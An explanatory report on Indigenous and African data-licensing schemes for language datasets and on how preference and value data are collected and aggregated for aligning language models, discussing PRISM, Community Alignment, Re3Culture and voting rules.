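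Data sovereignty can mean getting data as well as withholding it. Until recently, Māori tribes struggled to obtain the government's data about their own members. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a tribal data platform gave the tribes local vaccination rates, which they used to decide where to send outreach teams. The trust behind that platform, Te Kāhui Raraunga, now plans a storage network independent of government, according to *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026).

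New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, and its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. A licence can fill some of this gap, but only where the community holds rights that it can license. Local Contexts, an Indigenous rights project, began developing licences in 2008, but its *TK Licenses* page says that its partner communities' immediate concern was heritage material whose copyright they didn't hold. The project also offers digital labels that show users where material came from and how the community wants them to treat it. The labels have no legal force, so they depend on users' goodwill. The Passamaquoddy people of north-eastern North America have labels on wax-cylinder recordings from 1890 that are now in the Library of Congress.

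### Two African licences

In South Africa, the company Lelapa AI and its partners took a more commercial approach. Under the licence described in *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025), anyone may use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes, as long as they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. Commercial users must request a separate licence and pay a fee, which the partners waive for African businesses. A business counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African.

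Under the contract between the partners, all proceeds must pay for new datasets in isiXhosa "or, as may be agreed by the Parties, other African language". The partners could therefore agree to spend licence fees from isiXhosa data on new datasets in Zulu.

The first dataset under this licence is ViXSD, which contains ten hours of isiXhosa from eight paid speakers reading a government magazine. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand it to 893 hours within a year. Their stated assumptions don't seem to lead there. They start with monthly revenue of 1% of the dataset's original cost and increase it by 20% each quarter. Over a year that comes to

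$$3\times(1+1.2+1.44+1.728)\%\approx 16\%$$

of the original cost. If an hour of speech costs the same as before, this would buy less than two more hours.

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL, uses one document for everyone but gives users different duties depending on where they are. Its designers, Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino, are legal scholars in South Africa and Kenya. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary from the Kenyan research centre that helped to develop it, sets out the main terms:

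- Everyone who shares the data must credit its creators.
- Users in developing countries pay nothing. They must put the same licence on modified versions and check a recipient's location before sending data outside the developing world.
- Other users must pay royalties or provide another benefit before they use the data.
- A user who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically but can regain it by correcting the breach within 30 days.
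- If a country stops counting as developing, its users have five years to comply with the stricter terms.

The community that shares the data chooses the benefit it receives in return. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) suggests money, access to computers or an equal part in building the product. A separate "split sheet" records what each contributor did and what share they agreed on.

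Accounts of NOODL disagree about whether it restricts commercial use. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell products made from the data, but only outside those countries. That would stop a Kenyan start-up from selling a Dholuo app to Dholuo speakers in Kenya, which seems an odd result for a licence meant to help local developers. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text.

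NOODL treats every country that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income as "developing", so Chinese technology companies owe no benefit. Lelapa's researchers objected to this dividing line because there are large differences in power within the developing world. The Esethu licence, which drew on NOODL, instead separates Africa from everywhere else.

NOODL's first user was a group at Maseno University in Kenya working on Dholuo, a language with about 5 million speakers. People who helped create DhoNam, a Dholuo speech dataset, attended workshops on how to share it and chose the licence themselves. In April 2026, DhoNam was still the only dataset under NOODL.

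Cohere's Aya dataset, written largely by volunteers, has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and sell the material if they keep the required notices. The practical differences show up when a company wants to build a commercial product:

| Company | Aya (Apache 2.0) | ViXSD (Esethu) | DhoNam (NOODL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan start-up | Free | Free, but must request a commercial licence | Free, though accounts differ on where it may sell |
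| Chinese technology company | Free | Must request a licence and pay | Same terms as the Kenyan start-up |
| American technology company | Free | Must request a licence and pay | Must first pay or provide another benefit |

GhanaNLP, which builds language tools for Ghana, decides case by case whether to allow commercial use. This avoids having to define a "developing" country or an "African" company, but applicants can't know in advance whether they will be approved.

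### The dispute over open release

Open release spreads data widely because nobody has to ask permission. A student can start work immediately, and a small project doesn't need staff to read applications. Several Masakhane datasets have Creative Commons licences that require little more than crediting the creators.

Projects that restrict their data also benefit from openness. Te Hiku built its first recogniser from an open-source Mozilla model, Keegan and Eng used open-source speech software, and Lelapa's team tested ViXSD by fine-tuning an open speech model from Meta. All three projects would have been harder if the makers of those tools had insisted on approving each use. A defender of restriction can reply that Meta and Mozilla chose to give their work away and were able to do so, while a community whose language the state suppressed for decades is in a different position.

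Okorie and Omino argue that equal terms give unequal results when one user has a data centre and another has a laptop. In their composite story, based on conversations with African researchers, volunteers build a dataset for 20 languages and their funder releases it under CC0, which waives nearly all rights. A large company uses it to make a translation product that local schools can't afford, and the contributors feel betrayed.

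The local start-up in the story may have lost its market, even though it still has the data that was copied. Tarkowski argues that a large company can get a product to African users long before a local developer finds the money to build one. The argument for restriction therefore depends partly on whether anyone local would build something, given more time. Te Hiku did so with public funding. Where no local developer is likely to, keeping companies out may protect a market that never develops and leave speakers without a useful tool.

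A restrictive licence can also make data more available, when the alternative is not releasing it at all. Rajab and colleagues mention a collection of more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, that its makers didn't release because they had no licence that would benefit the people who created it. Some open releases, meanwhile, rest on weak consent. Okorie says that funders often require CC0, and that many of the language technologists at her workshops were using open licences without fully understanding them.

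### Enforcement and income

None of these licences has much of a track record yet. NOODL's designers accept that once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace someone who breaks the terms, "let alone proceed against" them. They propose that governments set a standard for all AI developers. Tarkowski also treats enforcement as unresolved, though he is sympathetic to NOODL and wrote his report for the Mozilla Foundation, which supported the licence's development.

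Breaches are harder to detect and undo once a model has been trained on the data. A community can compare a copied file with the original, but it can't easily tell from a model's parameters which recordings were used to train it. Deleting the file doesn't change the trained model, and reliably removing one dataset's influence may require retraining the model without it. A court might order that, but a village association would first have to find the breach and pay a lawyer.

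Te Hiku has more practical control over its data because it doesn't publish its archive. People use its tools under signed agreements, so it can refuse anyone before they get access. ViXSD, by contrast, is on the public platform Hugging Face, and its makers have also released models trained on it. An honest company will ask for a commercial licence, but the licence terms probably do little to stop a dishonest one.

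The evidence on income is no better. Esethu's published growth figures are projections. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) lists $15 million in funding among Te Hiku's achievements, but the station credits government programmes with supporting its language technology, so the figure doesn't show that the licence earns money. The best-supported benefit of control so far is that it helps persuade people to contribute, though the evidence for this comes mainly from Te Hiku.

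### Consent to a speech tool and consent to a general model

Someone who gave Te Hiku seven minutes of speech in 2018 agreed to help computers transcribe Māori, in a project run by Māori for the sake of the language. If a company used her recording to train a general-purpose model, the recording could contribute to a product that imitates Māori speakers, answers questions about their ancestors and serves customers anywhere. Her agreement covers none of these uses. An alignment team that wanted the recording for a good reason, such as representing Māori better, would still have to ask again.

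The data that would reveal most about a community's values is also likely to be the hardest to get. Communities have more reason to guard interviews with elders, which contain the elders' views on family, land and the dead, than recordings of set sentences, which show how people pronounce words. A developer who uses only openly licensed material will therefore tend to learn a community's values from what its institutions and least guarded members have published.

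A community may prefer to be absent from a global model, but it can't fully achieve that by withholding its own data. ChatGPT and Claude already write fluent Māori, in the standard form that schools and national television use. Keegan says companies scraped the training material for this without any Māori input. Te Hiku's refusal to open its archive keeps the elders' speech and stories out of such models, but the models still have the version of Māori that other people put online. Some speakers may still prefer that to a model that convincingly imitates their own dialect and that they don't control.

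Developers usually try to fill gaps in their data. Paying for more recordings may help when a gap comes from poverty or war. But if the gap exists because a community refused to share material, collecting the same material from another source would override the one preference that the community has clearly expressed.

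## Whose preferences are collected, and do they reveal values?

Translations and recordings can teach a model to use a language, but they contain much less about which of two fluent answers its speakers would prefer. Developers therefore also collect preference data. Since 2024, researchers have gathered this data from people in dozens of countries and found that a choice between answers can reveal little about the chooser's values.

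### From a click to a training signal

Suppose a user in Jaipur asks a chatbot how to comfort a grieving friend, sees two answers, and clicks on answer A. The developer stores the request, A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one. In one common method, a separate scoring program learns to give A a higher score than B, using the Bradley–Terry formula, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the scorer and adjusts the language model's own probabilities. Each click moves the model's parameters in the direction

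$$(1-P)\,\bigl[\nabla \ln \pi(A)-\nabla \ln \pi(B)\bigr].$$

Here $\pi(A)$ is the probability that the model writes A, $\nabla$ marks the parameter change that would raise the quantity written after it fastest, and $P$ is the chance, implied by the current model, that the user prefers A. The click makes A more likely relative to B, and it has the most effect when the model would have predicted the opposite choice. If A and B are nearly the same, the two terms nearly cancel and the click changes the model very little.

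When developers fine-tune a model on an answer that someone wrote, they raise the probability of that answer without comparing it with another. A Telugu speaker's paragraph about caring for elderly parents may well express her values, but it doesn't show which answers she would have rejected, or whether she would have preferred her neighbour's paragraph to her own.

The language projects have mostly collected text and speech. Their speakers also made judgements, mainly about quality, such as whether a translation was accurate or an example well written. AfriGuard's safety labels come closer to values, though its annotators labelled one text at a time instead of choosing between answers. One practical obstacle to collecting comparisons is that each needs two decent answers in the language, and a project that hasn't yet trained a model has nothing to generate them with.

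Preference datasets have mostly left out these languages. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that almost all of the datasets are in English only. A well-known Anthropic dataset contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, but 28 of those people made most of them, and the published data doesn't link choices to individuals.

### PRISM

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released the PRISM dataset in 2024 to collect preferences from a much wider group. It covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries and living in 38 (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, 2026). Participants first answered a survey about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a model. They then held 8,011 conversations with language models, rated the answers and wrote comments. They chose the topics, but for some conversations the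 organisers asked them to pick one related to their own values or one that people disagree about.

For the opening message of each conversation, the answers came from a pool of 21 models. After that, they came from whichever model the participant had preferred.

PRISM links each choice to an anonymous participant, so researchers can compare groups such as older and younger people. But only one person judged each prompt, so if a Kenyan and a Dane preferred different kinds of answer, the cause could be their values or the different questions they asked. Only 1% of the comparisons are in a language other than English.

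### Answers that are too alike

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, pointed out that annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown, and that current models tend to write answers that reflect similar values. Recruiting more annotators would not solve this problem.

To measure this, the researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples matched to each country's population on traits such as age, sex, education and region. Each person saw 20 prompts and picked one of four answers to each. One was a default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers chose the other three so that two took opposite positions on a value and one was balanced.

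Most of the prompts tested one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey. One scale runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, equality, participation).

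Within every country, people's choices varied widely on both scales. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular-rational, self-expression corner. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both scales. The models leaned the same way, though less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, but some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

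Some of the spread among people is probably due to chance. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on these two scales, or roughly seven per scale if the prompts were split evenly. Someone who picked at random among the three selected answers would typically score about 0.15 from the middle of a 0-to-1 scale. This weakens the evidence that people differ a lot, but not the evidence about the models, because their scores are averaged over all the prompts and still lean heavily to one side.

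One of the prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" When the researchers sampled four answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, all four began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. An annotator who thinks a good friend would send the user back to work could not express that view by choosing any of them. Across the prompts, a set of four answers from the same model included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably help, because it can change the wording without changing the values.

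### Deliberately varied candidates

As a simple remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", instead of sampling four independently. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. For the procrastination prompt, one of GPT-4o's answers then suggested working for just five minutes, and another defended slowing down to enjoy a conversation. Traditional answers now appeared in 60% of sets and survival-oriented ones in 53%.

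Zhang and colleagues tested whether this makes values easier to learn. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate answers. For each pair, a GPT-4o judge chose the answer closer to a given value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. The judge then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. A result of 50% means that training made no difference. These are the results for a small Llama model trained with DPO:

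| Value to learn | One model, independent answers | 21 models, PRISM's original answers | One model, varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Varied answers from one model did better than independent answers from 21 models, and this held for nearly every training method the researchers tried. An exception was showing the small model ten examples of survival-oriented answers in its prompt, which worked worse with varied answers than with PRISM's original answers.

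This experiment used no human preferences, since the same judge labelled the training data and graded the result. That was a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the candidate answers. The model couldn't learn even perfectly consistent preferences from answers that were too alike, so it would presumably struggle to learn people's preferences from them too. The experiment doesn't show whether people's messier choices would become as learnable as the judge's when the answers differ more.

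The model also limits how varied the answers can be. Even with the new instruction, 40% of the sets had no traditional answer. A value that is important to Hula speakers but absent from Llama's training text is unlikely to appear.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used varied answers to collect a dataset called Community Alignment over two rounds of annotation in 2025. For the first message in each conversation, annotators saw three varied answers and one default answer, all from Llama 3.3. For later messages, all four answers were varied.

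| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Where they lived | 38 countries | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts that several people judged | None | 2,582 with at least 10 people each |
| Written comments | After each conversation | For 44% of comparisons |
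| People in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 473 (US and UK) | 2,215 (all five countries) |

The overlap between annotators is probably the most useful addition. When ten people judge the same four answers, researchers can see how their judgments differ and test different rules for combining their votes.

The annotators were much less typical of their countries than YouGov's respondents. The researchers hired them through a data-labelling company. It required some English even from those who worked in Hindi or Portuguese, because the instructions were in English and the company's staff needed to check the written explanations. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and over 80% had finished a degree. Many annotators over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. The balanced subsets correct for age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers also tried to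 balance education but could not.

The choice of topics also limits what the overlapping judgements can reveal, because most of the overlap is on prompts that give people little reason to disagree about values. A model wrote these shared prompts under instructions to avoid politics, human rights, health and several other sensitive areas. They include requests for itineraries and for help with a company's culture statement. Annotators could raise religion, family or politics in their own prompts, but usually only one person judged the answers to those.

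### The reasons people give

Even when the answers differ in their values, people may choose between them for other reasons. Yao and colleagues looked for evidence of this in PRISM's written comments. They took 200 participants who had held at least three conversations about values or controversial subjects, which gave 775 conversations with classifiable comments. The language model GPT-5.4 labelled the reasons in each comment and could assign more than one label.

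| Reason | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factual content | 29.5% |
| Fluent writing | 17.4% |
| Several viewpoints presented | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the person's values | 11.4% |

If PRISM's answers were as alike as Zhang and colleagues found, people had little chance to choose by values. But that similarity doesn't seem to be the only reason for the low figure. Yao and colleagues also sorted the pairs into four groups by how much the answers differed in values. Comments mentioned values in 5.7% of conversations in the most similar group, 15.5% and 13.9% in the next two, and 10.4% in the group where the answers differed most.

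But comments are an imperfect guide to motives, because people don't always know or write down why they liked something. A participant who calls advice "helpful" may mean that she could accept it, which depends partly on her values. The 11.4% figure counts only those who mentioned values, so values may have influenced more of the choices. Even so, a developer who trains a model on one country's PRISM choices may mostly teach it that country's taste in clear and useful writing. The model could score better with those users without reflecting their values any better.

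### Re3Culture

Yao and colleagues, based at Microsoft Research Asia and several universities, built the Re3Culture dataset by asking people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore directly about their values. They report over 700 participants, but their counts by country add up to 924: 210 in China, 186 each in Japan and South Korea, and 342 in Singapore.

The researchers screened for a lasting connection to the culture. They considered nationality, ethnicity, where people lived and for how long, main language, family background and the culture people said they identified with, and required these to indicate the same culture overall. Participants also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models. The researchers then selected qualified people in batches, each time giving priority to groups they were short of. They sought a mix of ages and genders everywhere, of regions in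 China, of big-city and other residents in Japan and South Korea, and of ethnicities in Singapore. They aimed for coverage and don't claim that the samples match national populations.

Local companies recruited the participants, since Prolific, a website academics often use for this, had only dozens of people in China and Singapore.

Each participant first filled in two standard questionnaires. One measures ten basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, among them security, tradition, achievement and self-direction (choosing one's own path). The other measures six cultural dimensions from the work of Geert Hofstede. Participants then repeated a longer task for at least 12 situations or three hours:

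1. Choose a topic, such as respect for elders, and write three to five ranked principles about how people in the culture should behave.
2. Choose a question on the topic. It has to score at least 4 out of 5 for its importance to the culture's values, for how differently other cultures would answer it, and for being realistic.
3. Pick the values that matter for the question from a list, add any that are missing, and rank them.
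4. Write an answer that follows the ranking, and list responses that would be inappropriate.

The result is 21,631 principles and 6,402 answered questions. Yao and colleagues also used the data to test regional models.

Language models did much of the preparation. GPT-5.2 selected the questions that involved values, and in a test on 100 questions it found 78% of those that human labellers had marked as suitable. Models then answered as members of different cultures, and the researchers dropped questions whose answers didn't differ enough between cultures. The value lists also came from these role-played answers, which software grouped into 396 values such as "maintaining social harmony and stability". Participants could reject questions and add their own values, which is an important safeguard, but they could not restore a question that was dropped because the models' answers missed a real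 disagreement.

### Personal views and perceived community views

Participants did the ranking and answering twice for each question. They first gave the view they believed was broadly accepted in their community, even if they disagreed with it, and then their own.

A participant's community view and personal view can be quite different. One Singaporean considered whether a person should stay in the background and avoid the spotlight. For the community view, the participant ranked modesty first, then rewarding achievement, then social harmony. For the personal view, the participant ranked achievement first, followed by personal growth and being genuine, left modesty out, and answered that nobody should be forced to stay in the background.

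A record that doesn't separate these views can mislead a developer. Suppose most people in a town privately think that a daughter may refuse to support an abusive father, but each believes that the neighbours would condemn her. A project that asks residents what people in the town believe would record a strict duty to support him, and a chatbot trained on those records would help maintain a rule that most residents reject. But a daughter who asks how her relatives will react needs to know what the community expects, and an average of private opinions could leave her badly unprepared. So a developer may need both kinds of record for different requests.

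Across the whole sample, personal and perceived values were similar but not the same. Yao and colleagues suggest that perceived values may exaggerate the most visible norms, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in what people privately think. But their quality checks affected the comparison. Participants failed review if their personal and community answers were very similar more than 80% of the time. This probably caught some people who were copying answers from one perspective to the other, but it also put pressure on people who really do agree with their community to report differences. Reviewers could also send back a community answer that they thought represented only a very small minority, which makes the recorded norms look more uniform.

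### Differences inside a culture

To compare groups, Yao and colleagues averaged the Schwartz questionnaire scores, which run from 0 to 5, after subtracting each person's own average so that people who rate everything highly don't distort the result. The distance between groups $G$ and $H$ is the average gap over the ten values:

$$D(G,H)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\left|\mu_{G,j}-\mu_{H,j}\right|,$$

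where $\mu_{G,j}$ is group $G$'s average score on value $j$. The distance between cultures was 0.354. Between demographic groups within a culture, such as age groups, it was 0.306. Replacing "the Japanese view" with the view of young Japanese people could therefore introduce an error almost as large as the difference between two countries.

Both gaps are only about a third of a point, and small groups differ more by chance. Assuming individual scores on a value have a standard deviation of 0.8, two random groups of 30 from the same population would differ by about 0.17 on average, compared with about 0.06 for two groups of 200. So chance probably inflates the 0.306 gap more than the 0.354 gap. But it is unlikely to explain all of the 0.306 gap, because random subsets of a community resembled the full sample more closely than demographic subgroups did. Wu and Bodhwani similarly note that an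 estimate by age, gender and religion together may rest on very few people.

Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with different participants and a different method. On their everyday prompts, the two Inglehart–Welzel scales explained little of the difference between countries, while people within each country varied a lot. They suspect this is because the prompts were not political. Setting a chatbot's values by the user's country would miss most of that variation.

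### Questionnaires and concrete situations

Researchers often compare models with populations through surveys, which ask about values in general terms. They can use Re3Culture to check whether a person's general answers predict what that person prioritizes in a concrete situation.

For each question, GPT-5.4 matched the participant's ranked values to Schwartz's ten. The researchers then took pairs of values that the participant had ranked differently and checked whether the questionnaire put them in the same order. For example, if someone put self-direction above security when advising a friend who wanted to leave a stable job for art, the orders matched when the questionnaire also scored self-direction higher. They matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

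This is partly because people's priorities depend on the subject. On average across the four cultures, conformity had more weight than self-direction in questions about law and rights (0.201 against 0.153), but much less in questions about personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). A person can hold both sets of priorities without contradiction, but a single ranking can't represent them.

The test was also fairly crude, since the questionnaire has only 21 items for ten values, and any mistake GPT-5.4 made in matching the values would push the result towards 50%. A person's own questionnaire predicted better than those of people with very different profiles, so it contains some information. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a model with the right survey averages would also give suitable advice on particular problems.

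### The same answer for different values

Two participants in Singapore considered whether neighbours should pressure residents to follow requests to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. Both said following the requests should be a personal choice and neighbours should not apply pressure. Their answers were almost identical in meaning, with a similarity score of 0.969 out of a maximum of 1. But the first participant's values were educating people with facts and using resources responsibly. The second ranked respect for people's freedom first, then keeping participation voluntary, then adapting support to individual needs.

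Suppose a developer collecting preference data had asked them to choose between two answers: X, that neighbours should insist, and Y, that each household should decide. Both would choose Y. A third person might choose Y because it was shorter. The developer would then have three identical records, and each would raise $r(Y)-r(X)$ in the same way.

The missing reasons matter when the model has to predict answers to a new question, such as whether the building's manager should post every flat's electricity use in the lobby to encourage saving. The first participant might approve, since it informs people and may reduce waste. The second would more likely see it as pressure. The three records don't help the model predict this disagreement, because the training signal includes only the participants' choices. More clicks on the same question wouldn't recover the reasons. Clicks on other questions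 might, but only if the two sets of values happened to lead to different answers.

Re3Culture keeps the reasons behind answers by recording how each writer ranked their values. To test whether the rankings add anything, Yao and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each answer fitted its writer's ranking. It rated 95.3% of answers as fitting, and 84.5% when the researchers swapped the top two values. The order therefore carries some information, but most answers were compatible with either order. The 95.3% figure is also partly a result of the rules, because participants were told to write answers that followed their rankings and reviewers returned those that didn't.

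The rankings were most alike among people from the same culture answering questions on the same topic, and less alike when either changed. A developer might therefore apply Japanese participants' responses to one family question to another family question, but with much less confidence to a question about work.

All four cultures in Re3Culture have large amounts of digital text and attract strong commercial interest, so the findings may not carry over to speakers of low-resource languages. The full procedure would also be expensive for a small project. The researchers paid their recruiting companies $15 to $28.50 per participant-hour. At those rates, three hours from each of 150 people would cost roughly $6,750 to $12,800, hundreds of times what Vavanagi spent on technology.

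A small project could still ask people why they prefer an answer, which is the cheapest part to copy. Somebody then has to interpret their comments. Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to do this for PRISM, but a community might reasonably prefer to do it itself.

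## How do projects settle disagreements about values?

Many language projects have never settled a dispute about values openly. Two speakers may disagree about what counts as a respectful answer, but the dataset usually needs one version, so whoever is annotating, reviewing or coordinating chooses it. Vavanagi's reviewers send doubtful translations back, AfriGuard's coordinator checked the safety labels, and Re3Culture's reviewers could return an account of a community's norms that they thought too unusual. This was quality control, but some of the decisions were also about values.

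### Decisions left to annotators

In many languages, speakers have to choose how formal to be. A French speaker has to call the listener *tu* or *vous*, and a chatbot that uses *tu* may seem friendly to a student but rude to her grandmother. Aya's organisers let annotators decide how formal to be, so the dataset contains whatever mix they preferred. One person wrote all the Sindhi data, so it reflects only that person's idea of politeness.

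Where a language had several contributors, they could edit one another's work. Singh and colleagues describe a leaderboard that gave two points for writing a new example and up to three for reviewing someone else's, with one each for rating it, editing the prompt and editing the answer. A contributor who rewrote a formal answer in a casual style could therefore earn a point whether or not other speakers preferred the change.

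Aya's contributors also disagreed about what counts as a separate language. The question is partly about status, because people may take the word "dialect" to mean that their speech is a lesser form of another language. It also affected the dataset. Aya's platform offered 182 languages, including some dialects, and a small variety listed separately could be left out if it received fewer than the minimum of 50 contributions. If the organisers merged it with a larger language, its text would stay in the dataset but would no longer be labelled with its own name.

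Leaving such choices to annotators takes little effort, and a fluent speaker will usually choose better than a distant organiser. But nobody records the choice. A developer who later trains on the data sees a formal answer and can't tell whether every speaker would have written it that way or whether one editor won an argument.

### Voting

Masakhane's members voted on their meeting agendas, which is fairly safe because anyone who loses can propose their item again the next week. A vote on how a model should answer has longer-lasting effects, and its result can depend on how the organisers count the votes.

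In a hypothetical case, two communities disagree about whether a chatbot should give answer X or answer Y. Community A has 1,000 annotators, and 70% of them choose X. Community B has 100, and 20% of them choose X. If the project pools all the votes, X gets 720 out of 1,100, or 65.5%, and wins. If the project weights the communities equally, X gets 45%, the average of 70% and 20%, and Y wins. The project could also give each community the answer most of its annotators chose, which is X for A and Y for B.

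| Rule | Result | Overruled in A | Overruled in B | Total overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all votes | X for everyone | 300 | 80 | 380 (34.5%) |
| Equal weight per community | Y for everyone | 700 | 20 | 720 (65.5%) |
| Separate answers | X for A, Y for B | 300 | 20 | 320 (29.1%) |

Pooling and equal weighting are both special cases of a weighted vote. If community A has a share $w$ of the total weight, support for X is

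$$0.7w+0.2(1-w)=0.2+0.5w,$$

so X wins whenever $w$ is above 0.6. With 100 annotators in B, pooling gives A that much weight as soon as it has more than 150 annotators. The other 850 don't change the winner, but the example shows how much recruitment matters. A community can win a pooled vote because it has more people with laptops and free time, even if the two populations are the same size.

Ordinary preference training is close to a pooled vote, but it counts comparisons instead of people, so an annotator who judges 500 pairs has ten times the influence of one who judges 50. A developer who uses it has chosen a voting rule, usually without discussing it as one.

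Equal weighting overrules almost two-thirds of the annotators in the table, but without it a small community would lose every time it disagreed with a large one. Switzerland combines the two rules by requiring constitutional amendments to win a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. In November 2020, a proposal to make companies liable for abuses abroad won 50.7% of the vote but failed because most cantons rejected it, so the existing law stayed in force. A chatbot has no existing law to fall back on when a vote fails. The nearest equivalent is probably an answer that presents both X and Y.

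Giving each community its own answer overrules the fewest people in this example. It can never overrule more people than a single answer would, because each community gets what most of its members want. But the 20 people in B who prefer X would have won a pooled vote, and with separate answers they are outvoted within B. The developer also has to know which community each user belongs to. And some decisions must have the same outcome for every community, such as whether a shared dataset may include the voices of people who have died.

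### Is a country the right unit?

Equal weighting and separate answers both require somebody to decide what a community is, and that decision can change the result even if no votes change. Suppose the organisers had ignored A and B and divided the same 1,100 annotators by age into two groups of 550. Equal weighting would then give X 65.5%, as pooling does, and X would win.

Researchers mostly draw them around countries, because international surveys come sorted that way. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested this choice with the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They took 47 questions on values and opinions and put each one to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times per model and always in English. Each model's most frequent answer became its position.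 They then scored how close person $p$ was to model $m$:

$$A_{p,m}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{|a_{p,q}-a_{m,q}|}{R_q}\right).$$

Here $a_{p,q}$ and $a_{m,q}$ are the person's and the model's answers to question $q$, $R_q$ is the number of possible answers, and $Q$ is the set of questions that all the models answered. A score of 1 means the person and the model gave the same answer to every question in $Q$.

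People in Sweden were closest to the models and people in Bulgaria were furthest away, with a gap of about 0.09. The gaps for any single social characteristic were smaller. The widest was for religion, about 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims, while men and women differed by only about 0.01. Richer and better-educated people were closer to the models.

Countries' populations also differ, so Sweden's lead could simply reflect its education and income levels. To check, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social make-up, but the differences between countries hardly shrank.

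They then tried to predict each person's score. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation, depending on the model. Fifteen social characteristics together, including age, education, income and religion, explained about as much or less. Country and social characteristics combined explained the most, between 28% and 43%. This is good evidence that neither can replace the other, but even together they left more than half of the variation unexplained.

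How much country mattered depended on the questions. For most of the models, country explained much less on the 21 questions that measure Schwartz's basic values than on the full set, which also covers trust in institutions, climate change and gay rights. Answers on those topics may reflect a country's politics and media. This may help reconcile the European result with Re3Culture and Community Alignment, which found that people within a country differed a great deal on personal and everyday matters. A developer might reasonably use country to represent opinions about the European Union but find it a poor guide to advice about a family quarrel.

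The study is limited because it measures how far people's answers are from a model's rather than from one another's. On a scale from 0 to 10, if the model answers 5, people who answer 2 and 8 get the same score despite disagreeing sharply. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did tend to choose the midpoint. Wightman and colleagues also dropped eight questions that at least one model always refused to answer, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. So the study probably misses some of the disagreement that a voting rule would have to handle.

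### Recognised guardians

A community can leave decisions to people whose authority its members already accept, instead of voting. Te Hiku Media's guardianship of Māori recordings works this way, and the guardians can refuse a use that most contributors wouldn't have thought to object to.

This works best for questions of permission, because somebody has to answer them for the group. It seems less suitable for questions on which members are entitled to disagree. Suppose a developer asks a council of elders whether a daughter must support a father who abused her. The elders may well give the rule they were taught. Younger members, or women in a community whose recognised leaders are men, may have no way to correct the answer.

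Guardians can also disagree. The proposal for the Waikato-Maniapoto synthetic voice would give three iwi joint responsibility, and if two wanted to allow a use and the third didn't, they would need a further rule to settle it. An outside developer faces a related problem when two organisations claim to speak for the same community, because the developer helps decide which has authority by choosing one to negotiate with.

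### Group deliberation

In a deliberation, people discuss a question before anyone records a result. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *STELA*, a study of how communities can help write rules for language models. They worked with four historically under-represented groups in the United States. The process starts with choosing themes, moves to group discussion of a model's sample answers, and ends with drafting and reviewing rules.

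The sample answers matter because people often can't state a norm until they see something break it. For example, a participant might first say that a chatbot should always be neutral, then read a neutral answer about whether her own ethnic group is lazy and decide that neutrality is wrong when the question is an insult. A survey with only the question "Should chatbots be neutral?" would have recorded her first view.

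The participants supply the reasons in this process, but the researchers choose the themes and samples and turn the conversation into rules. A confident speaker can also sway a small group, and people may keep an unpopular opinion to themselves when their neighbours are listening. Bergman and colleagues held separate discussions with each group, which should make it easier to raise experiences that outsiders don't share. But if discussions with two groups lead to conflicting rules, the developer still has to choose between pooling, equal weight and separate answers, although with a better idea of what each group would lose.

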